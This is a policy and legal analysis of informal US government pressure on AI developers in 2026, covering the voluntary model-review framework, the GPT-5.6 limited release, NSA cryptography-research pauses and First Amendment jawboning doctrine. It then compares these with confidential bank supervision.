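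Section 3(c), the denial of any licensing requirement, begins "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. Officials therefore cannot use section 3 as their authority for a licensing system, but they keep their powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Lutnick used one of these powers ten days later. Section 5 also provides that the order creates no right enforceable against the government, so a developer could not sue on the ground that officials were ignoring section 3(c).

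The president cited his general authority under the Constitution and laws but, as Just Security pointed out, no particular statute. He had little need for one because companies could decline his offer.

Developers face no formal penalty for declining to join the framework. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the framework would have gaps if major developers stayed out, and noted that those who joined might face more probing questions about their models' design and training data. It also suggested that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic would affect compliance across the industry. A developer that stays out may first hear the government's objections after release, when customers already depend on the model, and the action against Anthropic had just shown what consequences such late objections could have.

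Developers were cooperating with the government before the June letter. The Commerce Department already had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in early May it announced others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported then that the companies saw a need to work with the government "to avoid more draconian steps". This was five weeks before the letter, so fear of something worse was one of their motives even before officials had made an example of anyone.

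Much less has been public about the framework since officials completed it in August, because they have not released the text, and the advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Most of the available information comes from unnamed people. In July, one told CNBC that a new cybersecurity clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, would put the White House in charge of deciding which companies could use new models. Another said that developers would need explicit government approval for their early partners, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). If that is accurate, the practice has moved well away from the order, under which developers "collaborate" with officials on choosing those partners.

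### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

In late June the administration asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. One unnamed source told Axios that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, both in the White House. A source also said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had discussed the model that Wednesday with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had "tested and approved" it.

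OpenAI confirmed the request when it announced the model on 26 June. It wrote that it had shown the government its plans and the model's abilities, and that "at their request" it was starting with a limited preview. It added that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend networks. The Center for American Progress quotes a blunter post by Altman, which began "Bad news" and explained that the company had been planning an open launch.

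The accounts differ on who chose the partners. Axios's source described them as "government-approved", which would mean officials could turn a customer away. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government who was participating. No public list of partners or criteria settles the question.

Nobody publicly cited a legal authority for the request. The framework did not yet exist, and section 3(c) rules out using the executive order to compel a delay. Axios's source said that officials had stepped in because GPT-5.6 was "Mythos-like" in ability, and that they were now treating models of that calibre this way.

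OpenAI could see what might happen if it refused. When OpenAI announced the preview, Fable 5 had been offline for two weeks, and the cabinet member who had shut it down had just spoken to Altman. A limited preview was a small concession by comparison. Altman told staff that he hoped for a wider release a "couple of weeks later", and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for one. Clearance therefore took about 12 days, during which OpenAI could still serve its partners.

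This does not prove that fear of an export order was the reason. According to Axios's source, OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the action against Anthropic. It may have wanted government testers to look for faults, or wanted to stay on good terms with a large customer. OpenAI said a short-term limit was "the strongest path to broader availability". A company could say this about a reasonable compromise or about giving in to a threat it preferred not to mention.

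### Voluntary review or licensing in practice

The administration says companies make these decisions themselves. A White House official told CNBC in July that the government does not approve AI releases, that developers join in testing and meetings by choice, and that they alone decide when and how widely to release a model. Considerable evidence supports this. Section 3(c) is explicit, the order contains no penalties, and a developer that released a covered model without review would not be breaking it. Developers had agreed to government testing well before June and had their own reasons to want it. The Federal Register's text also offers them benefits in return, including the use of a classified benchmark that they could not build themselves.

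Critics on both sides of politics reply that the programme is no longer voluntary in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), posted on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, called it a "de facto involuntary" system of preapproval. Adam Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, accepts that no single step created a licensing system, but he thinks the steps together did, because the administration now sets the standard, influences who gets early access, and decides when the public may have a model. He treats the export controls on Anthropic as an "implicit threat" to every later release. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published in October in the online journal Lawfare, described a "de facto" licensing system whose framework was still unpublished. Outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether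 it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Some of the president's allies, on the opposite side of the debate, shared this worry. In May, David Sacks reportedly helped stop the first signing of the order by passing on concerns that a voluntary review could turn into licensing and give China the lead, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein. After the GPT-5.6 request, he publicly warned against straying from a pro-innovation strategy (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026), though he had defended the action against Anthropic two weeks earlier.

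"Licensing" describes fairly accurately what a sensible developer would now do, although releasing a model without permission is not illegal. The clearest evidence that the process was voluntary would be a developer that refused a request to hold back a powerful model, released it, and suffered nothing, but there is no public example of this. In one well-documented case of the reverse, Anthropic left its models online on 12 June after officials had asked it to act, and the order came within hours. One case is weak evidence, particularly because officials said they were responding to a specific danger and not to disobedience. But Kessler's remark in July suggests that they were content for other companies to learn from it.

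Frazier and Rozenshtein make the best argument for keeping the framework anyway. They wrote in May, before the order was final, that without a framework the government would still get access to models, but through back channels and on terms that changed from case to case. They quote the former White House adviser Dean Ball, who called this "opaque and essentially lawless". A framework with a fixed window and a known threshold would be better, even if companies felt obliged to join. The 30-day window is public but the threshold is not, and the GPT-5.6 request came before either was in operation.

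### The NSA and cryptography research

The NSA's requests went further because they covered what companies could study, not only what they could sell. The NSA breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause.

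The New York Times reported that the NSA also asked the two companies to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). Two unnamed sources told Reuters, in a report carried by Geo News, that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused such research, but VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them had.

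Those sources said the NSA was also considering security clearances for people doing sensitive cryptography work at AI companies, limits on customers' ability to search for weaknesses in codes, and a requirement that the NSA see any significant finding first. It had already shared the proposals with the companies. Reuters could not establish whether the NSA meant them as formal requirements, how it would impose them, or which agency would enforce them.

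No legal authority for the pause is public either. The Commerce Department, not the NSA, has historically controlled the spread of American cryptography. The government has often required clearances for private employees on sensitive government work, but it has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. In the 1990s it tried and failed to control the use and export of many advanced encryption programs. A formal restriction might therefore lead to a long fight, which gives officials a reason to prefer a request.

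The consequences of refusing are less clear here than in the case of GPT-5.6, because no one has reported a threat. But the NSA's director decides which models the executive order covers, so a company that refused him in October would have had to deal with him again at its next release. It would also have risked provoking the government into seeking compulsory rules, and being blamed if a rival state stole its results. But according to one of the Reuters sources, Anthropic lost nearly two months of research by complying, at a time when some estimates placed Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Some foreign cryptographers faced the prospect that the government would classify their own work and bar them from seeing it.

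The companies may have agreed with the request. They had brought their progress to the government's attention themselves, and Altman said on a podcast that encryption was "a little bit of special case" in which officials were right to decide how the work was done and who saw it. His on-the-record statement is better evidence of OpenAI's view than anything from an unnamed source, although the head of a company that deals constantly with the government has reasons to be tactful. But researchers at the companies complained, according to the Reuters sources, that leading American laboratories were at a standstill just when old codes most needed checking.

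Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, doubted that a pause could work, because foreign companies would keep working on the same mathematics. He also pointed to the NSA's divided role, telling Reuters that with the agency one never knows "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots" (Wheatley, 2026, *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*). An early look at a new weakness would help the NSA warn the public, but would equally help it read other people's messages. A company that receives a private request from the NSA cannot easily tell which purpose the request serves.

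VandeHei's claim about several rejected or withdrawn models is the hardest of the year's reports to assess. He made it on 6 December in a passage about the NSA, but the sentence refers to the administration as a whole, so it does not establish that the NSA rejected anything. He gave no dates. He may have been counting Fable 5, Mythos 5 and the delayed versions of GPT-5.6, which would add little to what was already public. If he meant others, at least one developer has held back a model because the government wanted it to, without its customers, its competitors or, as far as anyone outside can tell, Congress hearing about it.

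## When government pressure becomes unlawful coercion

A company's fear of an agency does not by itself make the agency's request unlawful. The main legal limit on government pressure, or jawboning, is the First Amendment's protection of free speech, so its reach depends on what officials want as well as how hard they push. In *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* (2026), the law professor Genevieve Lakier recounts that President Kennedy's critics accused him of jawboning in the early 1960s, when he threatened steel companies with antitrust investigations and the loss of Pentagon contracts to stop them raising prices. The First Amendment would have been little help to the companies because steel prices are not speech, but a publisher under the same pressure to withdraw a book would have had a strong case. A developer under pressure to hold back an AI model falls somewhere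 between the two.

### The Rhode Island book notices

The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had created a Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth, which could recommend prosecutions but had no power to ban a book or fine anyone. The commission sent a wholesale distributor, Max Silverstein & Sons, at least 35 notices on official stationery, naming publications it considered "objectionable" for readers under 18. In one notice, it wrote that cooperation would "eliminate the necessity" of recommending prosecution. It also sent its lists to the police, and an officer usually visited Silverstein to ask what it had done in response. Silverstein stopped filling orders, collected unsold copies from shops and returned them to the publishers.

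Four publishers sued. Rhode Island replied that the commission only gave advice, which Silverstein was free to ignore. The Court agreed that ignoring the advice was legal, but held that Silverstein had not complied voluntarily, because people do not lightly disregard "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. The Court also objected to the procedure. The commission gave no notice or hearing before it listed a book, no court reviewed the lists, and Silverstein had to guess what was wrong with each title.

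Justice Harlan dissented, partly because a distributor or publisher could always ask a court to rule, or refuse to comply and wait for a prosecution. The majority had explained in a footnote that a distributor might do neither, because losing a few titles gives it little reason to fight. The publishers, who had more money at stake, therefore had to be able to sue. The majority also allowed private consultation when officers genuinely want to help a distributor obey a valid law.

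### The four factors and the NRA

Lower courts spent the next six decades working out when a request becomes a threat. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), several appeals courts weigh four factors, none of them decisive:

1. the official's choice of words and tone
2. whether the official has regulatory authority
3. whether the recipient perceived a threat
4. whether the official referred to adverse consequences.

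An official's request can be coercive even when one factor only weakly supports that finding. A New York City borough president had little direct power over a billboard company when he asked it to remove a church's controversial sign. But he wrote on official letterhead, mentioned the company's "substantial economic benefits" from its billboards in the borough, and told it to contact his legal counsel. An appeals court found that the letter contained an implicit threat.

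The Supreme Court returned to the subject in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo headed the New York agency that regulates insurers and banks. In 2017 she began investigating insurance sold through the National Rifle Association (NRA), some of which unlawfully covered intentional crimes. The NRA alleged that after the Parkland school shooting in February 2018, Vullo met executives of Lloyd's, the insurance market, and told them she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. In April she sent insurers and banks letters encouraging them to review their ties to the NRA. Lloyd's cut its ties in May. Lloyd's and two other firms eventually paid fines totalling $13.3 million.

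The Second Circuit appeals court had considered the meeting and the letters separately and found nothing unlawful. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that a plaintiff must allege conduct that, in context, someone could reasonably understand as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress the plaintiff's speech. An offer to overlook violations can be as coercive as a threat to prosecute them. The fact that some of the insurance was illegal did not shield Vullo from the NRA's claim. Because the case was at an early stage, the Court assumed the NRA's allegations were true and did not decide whether they were.

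Lakier reads *Vullo* as a categorical rule that officials may never deliberately use threats or promises to get around the First Amendment, even if the threat is small or fails. That reading would overrule the approach of courts such as the Ninth Circuit, which had looked for pressure strong enough to "overwhelm" the company. Bloomberg Law's *Financial Regulators See Win in High Court's Narrow NRA Ruling* (2024) interpreted the decision much more narrowly, as leaving regulators wide latitude. The opinion supports Lakier on small threats, since its test does not require that the pressure overcome the company's will. But the official must also do something that a reasonable person would take as a threat, so a bad motive alone does not meet the test.

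The NRA's victory did not bring it damages. In July 2025, the Second Circuit held in *Nat'l Rifle Ass'n of Am. v. Vullo* (2025) that Vullo had qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless earlier cases had made it clear that their conduct was illegal. The earlier cases concerned pressure on speakers or on businesses that carried their speech, and insurers were neither. In February 2026, nearly eight years after the NRA sued, the Supreme Court refused to hear the case again, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. An AI developer seeking damages would face the same defence, because there is no settled precedent about officials delaying a model.

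### Pressure that nobody can trace

Less than a month after *Vullo*, the Supreme Court made hidden pressure much harder to challenge. During the COVID-19 pandemic, federal officials communicated extensively with social media companies about misinformation. Missouri, Louisiana and several users sued, and a district court limited those contacts. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Court reversed 6–3 without deciding whether the officials had coerced anyone. It held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case, because they could not trace their injuries to the officials or show that an order would prevent new ones.

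The plaintiffs wanted an order against future pressure, so past restrictions mattered only as evidence of what was likely to happen next. The lower courts had not established that a particular official had caused a platform to remove a particular post, even in the past. The platforms had their own rules. Facebook, for example, had targeted plaintiff Jill Hines's pages before almost all of its communications with the White House and the Centers for Disease Control, according to a passage of the opinion that National Review reproduced.

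Winning plaintiffs have usually had better evidence than outsiders can expect to find. Silverstein testified that he withdrew the books to avoid going to court. The chairman of one of the NRA's insurance partners told the NRA that his firm was leaving because it feared losing its licence. A customer waiting for an AI model would have to discover that officials had made a request, then show that the developer would otherwise have released the model and that a court order would bring the release forward. OpenAI's public statement about GPT-5.6 would help establish the request, but it would help less in showing that OpenAI would otherwise have released the model, because OpenAI also defended the short-term limit.

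The developer can easily prove that it received a request, but it has the most to lose by suing. Many of its customers will never learn of the request, though they have less to fear from the agency. *Bantam Books* addressed a similar problem by letting publishers sue when their distributor was afraid to. An AI developer is both publisher and distributor, so no one else with an equally large stake can sue in its place. *Murthy* does not make the pressure lawful, and a customer with documents linking a specific request to a specific loss could still have a case.

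The *Murthy* litigation ended in a settlement in March 2026, after the new administration stopped defending its predecessor's conduct. For ten years, the settlement bars the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) from threatening five social media platforms into censoring protected speech. According to Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026), it covers only the plaintiffs, and one critic called its concessions "decorative". CISA also helped set up the review of frontier models, which the settlement does not cover. The Justice Department (2026) settled a similar suit, *Berenson v. Biden*, in May. Officials have cited such settlements as proof of a past censorship campaign, but Lawfare points out that *Murthy* did not come close to proving one.

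### Useful contact and proposals for reform

In *Against Jawboning* (2015), Bambauer argued that officials increasingly regulate the internet through threats at or beyond the edge of their authority. He sorted pressure by how strongly officials compel a company and how clearly the law authorises it. After *Vullo* and *Murthy*, he proposed in *The Jawboning Cases End with a Bang Disguised by a Whimper* (2024) that courts ask about the threat, the official's authority to make it, and the official's power to carry it out. This test would suit AI better than the four factors, which combine authority and power in one question. The Commerce Department, for example, had weak authority over ordinary use when it sent its June letter to Anthropic, but ample power to stop that use.

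The same distinction works less well in Europe. The CELE essay *Jawboning and lawboning* argues that the European Union's Digital Services Act is so broad that officials can turn almost any demand about content into a legal obligation. It also argues that critics there should worry less about jawboning than about how platforms and users can contest official decisions.

Even critics of informal pressure want officials to keep talking to companies. Lakier accepts that most such pressure is lawful and that some of it makes powerful companies more responsive to the public. Officials may, for example, appeal to a newspaper's sense of civic duty when asking it to withhold a story that could harm national security. Lakier also cites Daphne Keller, who thinks officials should be free to "yell" at platforms because voters elect them to pursue policies. With AI, talking to companies also lets government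 testers who find a dangerous flaw tell the developer before attackers learn of it.

On 11 June 2026, the day before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, Senators Ted Cruz and Ron Wyden introduced the JAWBONE Act. It would let people sue federal agencies and officials who coerce, or try to coerce, social media companies, broadcasters or providers of AI systems over protected speech, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute Endorses Bipartisan Bill to Protect Against Government Jawboning*. Plaintiffs could seek damages even if the pressure failed. Agencies would also have to send Congress some of their communications with companies, according to Reason's *Bipartisan JAWBONE Act Targets Government Censorship Threats* (2026).

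Those reports could matter more than the lawsuits because they would not depend on an injured person first learning of the pressure. *Wyden, Cruz Introduce Legislation to Guard First Amendment Speech Rights*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, lists among the main obstacles to suing the difficulty of uncovering private communications and courts' practice of dismissing cases when officials leave office. The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee, and LegiScan's *JAWBONE Act* (2026) lists no later step. Even if the bill passes, its right to sue will help a developer only if the official's request concerned protected speech.

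In *Jawbreaking and Counterboning*, Reid proposes shifting more of the burden to companies by giving those that carry speech a legal duty to refuse unlawful demands. His example is the campaign in which Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, publicly threatened broadcasters, and which ended with the talk-show host Jimmy Kimmel temporarily off the air. Broadcasters could have recognised Carr's demand as unlawful, but an AI developer asked to delay a release over a classified risk would often be unable to tell whether the request was lawful, and could do real harm by guessing wrong.

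### Whether a model is speech

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) say the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms researchers write, but not model weights. They think it probably also protects text that people produce with a model, because the model is a tool for their own speech. They do not expect courts to treat the model as a speaker with rights of its own.

Their main precedent is *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about an encryption program called Snuffle. Its author argued that export licensing rules kept him from freely teaching or publishing his work. A district court agreed that his software was speech. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit did not extend this to object code, which instructs a machine and does not communicate with people. The decision is not binding precedent, and later courts have looked at how far a program is functional and how far it is expressive. A frontier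 model is both, since it can break into a network and explain a law to a student.

The case for protecting a release is strongest from the user's side. A user without access loses a means of writing and a source of information, including on subjects unrelated to security. The Rhode Island commission similarly claimed to protect children but kept its listed books from adults too. The technology trade group NetChoice goes further, arguing that AI developers have First Amendment rights of their own. The opposing view is that a safety limit on a machine is not censorship just because the machine produces words, and that users can still say whatever they like by other means.

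Even if releasing a model counts as speech, delaying the release on security grounds may not be the kind of suppression *Vullo* prohibits. That case concerns officials who want to punish or suppress speech they dislike, while an official worried about a model's hacking ability is not objecting to anyone's opinions. Justice Jackson stressed in her concurrence that coercion alone does not violate the First Amendment, since governments coerce people whenever they enforce the law.

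A developer could answer that good intentions do not excuse threats. In *Zieper v. Metzinger* (2007), police and FBI agents feared that a film would cause a riot and repeatedly pressed its maker to take it off the internet. The Second Circuit held that a jury could find unlawful coercion, although the officers received qualified immunity. The officers were concerned about public safety, but the film was plainly speech, and they feared the effect of its content on viewers. *Zieper* is therefore a much better comparison when officials fear that a model will explain an attack to a reader than when they fear its ability to attack computers, in which case the model is more like a tool.

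Under present law, a developer would probably lose a First Amendment challenge to a short delay based on a genuine test of a model's hacking ability. It would have a much better chance of winning if officials objected to the model's answers about politics. The NSA's requests on cryptography raise a more serious free-speech problem than the GPT-5.6 request because they concern research. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect AI research, though perhaps less fully when a company does it, and to presume that a scheme for classifying it is unconstitutional. The government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A method for breaking widely used encryption might pose such a threat, but a general ban on studying the subject would be harder to defend.

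### A request to limit a release

Suppose an agency official calls a developer and asks it to release a new model only to vetted partners for two weeks. The agency has a legal power that might let it stop the release, but it has never used that power against an AI model. Now suppose the official makes the same call ten days after the agency used that power to shut down a rival's product.

| Factor | No earlier action | After the rival's shutdown |
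|---|---|---|
| Words and tone | Polite; the official says the company may decline | The same |
| Regulatory authority | A possible power that the agency has never used on a model | A power that the agency has just shown it will use |
| Perception of a threat | The company's internal notes discuss refusal as a real option | The notes warn that refusal could bring the same treatment |
| Reference to consequences | None | None, although everyone on the call knows about the rival |

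The first call is persuasion. Only the second factor weighs toward coercion, and there is a distant possibility of legal action whenever a regulator talks to a company.

The second call is a much closer case because, under *Vullo*, judges must read a communication in context. The government would reply that if one act of enforcement turned every later request into a threat, an agency could never make a request after enforcing the law. That argument is persuasive if the agency had its own documented reason for acting against the rival. At an early stage, when a judge must draw reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour, the developer might well establish that the call was coercive, but it would probably need more evidence to win at trial.

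A single remark, such as "you saw what happened to them", could show coercion. So could an offer to drop an unrelated investigation, like the offer Vullo allegedly made to Lloyd's, or evidence that the agency had asked nothing of another developer with an equally capable model. The government would have a stronger case if it had promised in writing not to penalise a refusal, or if another developer had refused without consequences.

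None of these facts settles whether the agency was trying to suppress speech. If the agency's only concern is hacking, the developer may prove coercion and still lose. If an internal email shows that officials disliked how the model answered questions about the president, the developer has a strong claim even though the call was polite. If the agency later punishes the developer for speaking out, the developer could also claim retaliation, as Anthropic did successfully in its supply-chain dispute. The government could defend itself by proving that it would have taken the same action anyway.

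### What officials still need not do

Under this doctrine, an official who makes a request without a threat need not write the request down, give the company reasons, listen to a reply, keep a record or set an end date. *Bantam Books* condemned the lack of notice, hearings and review, but as faults in a system of censorship. A court that finds no coercion, or no suppression of speech, therefore does not consider those procedural faults. Even if a developer wins an order against further threats, an official may later repeat the request in words that avoid a threat.

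The doctrine may also give officials a reason to leave less evidence. Courts have counted official letterhead, stated consequences and a company's alarmed reaction in plaintiffs' favour, so a cautious government lawyer could reasonably conclude that a friendly phone call is legally safer than a letter.

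## What confidential bank supervision shows

Federal officials have sent confidential letters to banks for far longer than to AI companies, and much more law governs the letters to banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) do most of this work. Their examiners read a bank's private records, tell its directors what to correct, and forbid the bank to disclose what they said. The agencies use formal orders much less often. Their experience is the best available guide to what would happen if AI agencies made private letters a permanent practice.

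### From examination to enforcement

Examiners normally inspect each bank on site once a year, and the agencies assign permanent teams to the largest ones. *When Bank Examiners Get It Wrong* (Julie Andersen Hill, 2015) describes how examiners turn their findings into a rating. Under a system known as CAMELS, they score the bank from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, and then give it an overall score. The overall score is not an average, and one problem can affect several scores. For example, examiners who find many doubtful loans may lower the bank's scores for assets and management, and then its overall score.

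Examiners list problems that a bank's board of directors must deal with as "matters requiring attention" in the examination report or a separate supervisory letter. They were using that heading by 1951, fifteen years before Congress let the agencies issue cease-and-desist orders, according to OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026). If the bank does not correct the problem, the agency can ask it to sign an informal agreement. Stronger, formal measures include cease-and-desist orders, fines and the removal of officers. As a last resort, the agency can end the bank's deposit insurance or have the bank closed.

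A matter requiring attention falls between a request and an order. The OCC and the FDIC require a bank to act on one, but they accept that failing to fix it is not in itself an "unsafe or unsound practice", the ground for many of their penalties. Banks usually comply anyway. Like any regulated company, a bank has to keep dealing with its regulator, and a bank with a poor rating pays more for deposit insurance and may need permission to change its senior managers. Hill cites a trade newsletter's estimate that a formal enforcement action costs a community bank with $100 million in assets between $750,000 and $1 million.

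The agencies also gain influence from their power to approve mergers. Daniel Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, explains in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026) that an agency can withhold approval because it doubts the quality of a bank's management. Mergers are often urgent, so a bank that has been slow to answer its examiners may become much more diligent once it wants to buy a competitor.

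### A letter the bank may not show

Anthropic published a statement about the Commerce Department's June letter on the day the letter arrived. A bank could face prosecution for doing the same with a supervisory letter. The examination report remains the regulator's property even in the bank's files, and Hill notes that a bank risks administrative and criminal penalties if it discloses nonpublic findings.

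The agencies have enforced confidentiality rules against people who were complaining about them. In 1999, an FDIC appeals committee agreed with an examiner that a bank had broken the confidentiality rule by sending copies of its appeal to members of Congress and to the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor. The credit union regulator banned a director from the industry for revealing a rating. A bank that disagrees with an agency largely has to argue with the agency that made the decision, whereas other companies can normally go to the press or their elected representatives.

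The FDIC's rule is the strictest. A bank may share some examination material with its parent company, but it needs the agency's approval to show confidential information to almost anyone else outside the bank. The agency concedes in *Disclosure of Information* (2026) that it routinely grants many of these requests and that requiring approval in such cases appears to serve "no significant policy or other objectives".

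The best reason for confidentiality is the danger of a bank run. Outsiders cannot tell how carefully a bank made its loans, so depositors who hear that examiners are worried may withdraw their money before they know whether the worry is serious. If enough do, a bank that could have recovered will fail. Similar banks may then lose deposits too, as happened after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023.

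### The dispute over discretion

Tarullo's defense of supervision starts from the fact that nobody can directly observe a bank's risk of failure, whereas an environmental agency can measure what comes out of a factory chimney. Regulators therefore set limits on things they can observe, such as how much capital a bank holds. A bank can satisfy those limits while quickly taking on risks that the rules did not anticipate. Examiners with access to its records can spot this and object even though the bank has broken no rule. Tarullo had already argued in *Bank Supervision and Administrative Law* (2022) that general administrative law can fit this continuing exchange between banks and officials badly.

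Other defenders rely more on history. *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision* (Conti-Brown and Vanatta, 2025) describes supervision as a long series of disputes between bankers and officials, some friendly and some not, in which discretion is central. *Why Supervise Banks?* (Menand, 2021) grounds official discretion in the bank's charter. In Menand's account, the government lets banks create money, a public function, and supervisors oversee them much as a principal oversees a contractor.

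The critics mostly accept that examiners need discretion, but object to how little anyone can learn about how they use it. The banking lawyer Margaret Tahyar (2025) told Congress that there are "no overall studies on the effectiveness of supervision". She suggested releasing very old examination reports for researchers to study, but not recent ones. A report on a bank's condition decades ago seems unlikely to start a run today.

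Tarullo defends supervision, but he argues that it is prone to serious failures even under leaders who believe in it, partly because the work is hard to monitor. Senior officials cannot easily tell whether examiners are doing well, and Congress and the public have the same difficulty judging senior officials. An agency that responds by standardising its examiners' work may discourage the independent judgement that justified having examiners. Tarullo therefore agrees with the critics about much of what is wrong with supervision, although he would not replace it with ordinary rules and hearings.

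### How often banks appeal and win

Since 1994, a federal statute has required each agency to let banks appeal significant findings to an official who does not report to the person who made them. Hill collected the results of these appeals through 2012, partly with Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requests.

| Regulator and period | Appeals | Examiners upheld | Bank clearly won | Mixed result | Withdrawn, ineligible or other |
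|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCC ombudsman, 1994–2012 | 157 | 90 | 31 | 32 | 4 |
| Federal Reserve, 2001–2012 | 25 | 17 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| FDIC, 2005–2012 | 58 | 35 | 2 | 3 | 18 |

Banks won clear victories in 20% of their appeals to the OCC's ombudsman, 8% of those to the Federal Reserve and about 3% of those to the FDIC. The credit union regulator's committee had decided six appeals and overturned the agency's staff once, in a dispute over a $5,000 grant.

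The small number of appeals is more striking than their low success rate. The OCC's ombudsman decided nine appeals in 2012, or about one for every 200 of the 1,783 banks the agency supervised. Examiners may usually have been right, or banks may have settled their disagreements informally or been afraid to appeal. The OCC has since acknowledged that banks may think the process unfair or worry that an appeal would damage their relationship with the agency, according to Mondaq's *OCC Proposes Overhaul of Appeals Process*.

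The ombudsman's early years suggest that the design of the appeals process affects how many banks use it. The first ombudsman, Samuel Golden, reported directly to the head of the OCC, reconsidered the facts for himself and usually sent someone to visit the bank. He also travelled more than 200,000 miles in his first year to persuade bankers that they could appeal safely. His office decided 21 appeals in 1994 and 18 in 1995, though the banking troubles of the period probably account for some of those appeals.

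Elsewhere, the rules varied for no obvious reason. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York promised a completely new review, while the Kansas City Fed usually refused one. An appeal did not normally suspend the finding. The Federal Reserve published no decisions, so a bank could not learn how earlier, similar complaints had ended.

### The crypto pause letters

In 2022, the FDIC sent letters to banks that were offering or planning cryptocurrency-related services. It eventually released 25 letters to 24 institutions. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery found that the FDIC had told some banks to pause these activities or not to expand them, and had only asked others for more information. According to Brave New Coin's *FDIC Urged Banks to Pause Crypto Activities, Court Documents Reveal*, one letter told a bank that the agency would notify all its banks "at a later date" when it had decided what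 it expected of them, so the bank had no standard to meet and no end date for the pause.

The process could also be slow. In a letter dated 21 October 2022, published in FDIC (2025), officials recalled a meeting seventeen months earlier, in May 2021, where the bank's managers had described a newly announced partnership.

The public learned of the letters because the consultant History Associates, on behalf of the crypto exchange Coinbase, requested them under FOIA and sued the FDIC in June 2024. In December, a federal judge told the agency to "make more thoughtful redactions" because its first attempt seemed to lack a good-faith effort, according to Law360's *History Associates Incorporated v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation*. Banking Dive reported that on 3 January 2025 the FDIC released less heavily redacted versions and two new letters, but still hid the names of the banks and products.

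After the change of administration, the agency disclosed more than the court had required. On 5 February it released another 175 documents, of which 64 concerned the 24 banks and 111 were other records related to crypto, according to the House Oversight Committee (2025). In March it removed some earlier redactions and added two more documents.

Coinbase's chief legal officer called the letters proof of "a coordinated effort to stop a wide variety of crypto activity". The FDIC's new acting chairman thought the agency's approach had helped create a perception that it was "closed for business" to anyone interested in the technology. Both had reasons to criticise the previous leadership, but the letters do support a narrower complaint, that the FDIC was applying something close to an industry-wide policy one bank at a time, without publishing it or inviting comment. But according to Law360, the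 FDIC did not question banks' decisions to provide ordinary services to crypto companies in the letters released that January.

The letters also don't show that the FDIC was wrong about the risk. FTX, one of the largest crypto exchanges, collapsed in November 2022, and a cautious regulator could reasonably have wanted banks to wait. But the agency could have published that view as a general warning, without naming any bank and risking a run on it. Confidentiality did little here to protect depositors, but it shielded the policy from public criticism for more than two years.

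### The findings at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, the sixteenth-largest bank in the United States at the end of 2022, failed on 10 March 2023. It was then the second-largest bank failure in the country's history. In a review published that April, the Federal Reserve, the bank's main federal supervisor, counted 31 open supervisory findings at the bank's group when it failed, about three times as many as at similar firms. The Federal Reserve concluded that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems quickly.

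The bank seems to have complied with capital rules and other requirements for most of the period before it failed, so examiners were the main safeguard against the risks it was taking. They identified many problems but did not get them corrected promptly. Tarullo notes that the shortcomings at this bank and two others that failed that spring lasted for years, under agency leaders appointed by presidents of both parties.

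People draw opposite lessons from the 31 findings. The OCC and the FDIC think the failures show that supervisors should concentrate on serious financial risks and spend less time on policies and paperwork. Some commenters on the agencies' new rule replied that weak policies are often an early sign of financial trouble, and that examiners need freedom to object before losses appear. The count alone cannot settle the disagreement because it does not separate important findings from trivial ones.

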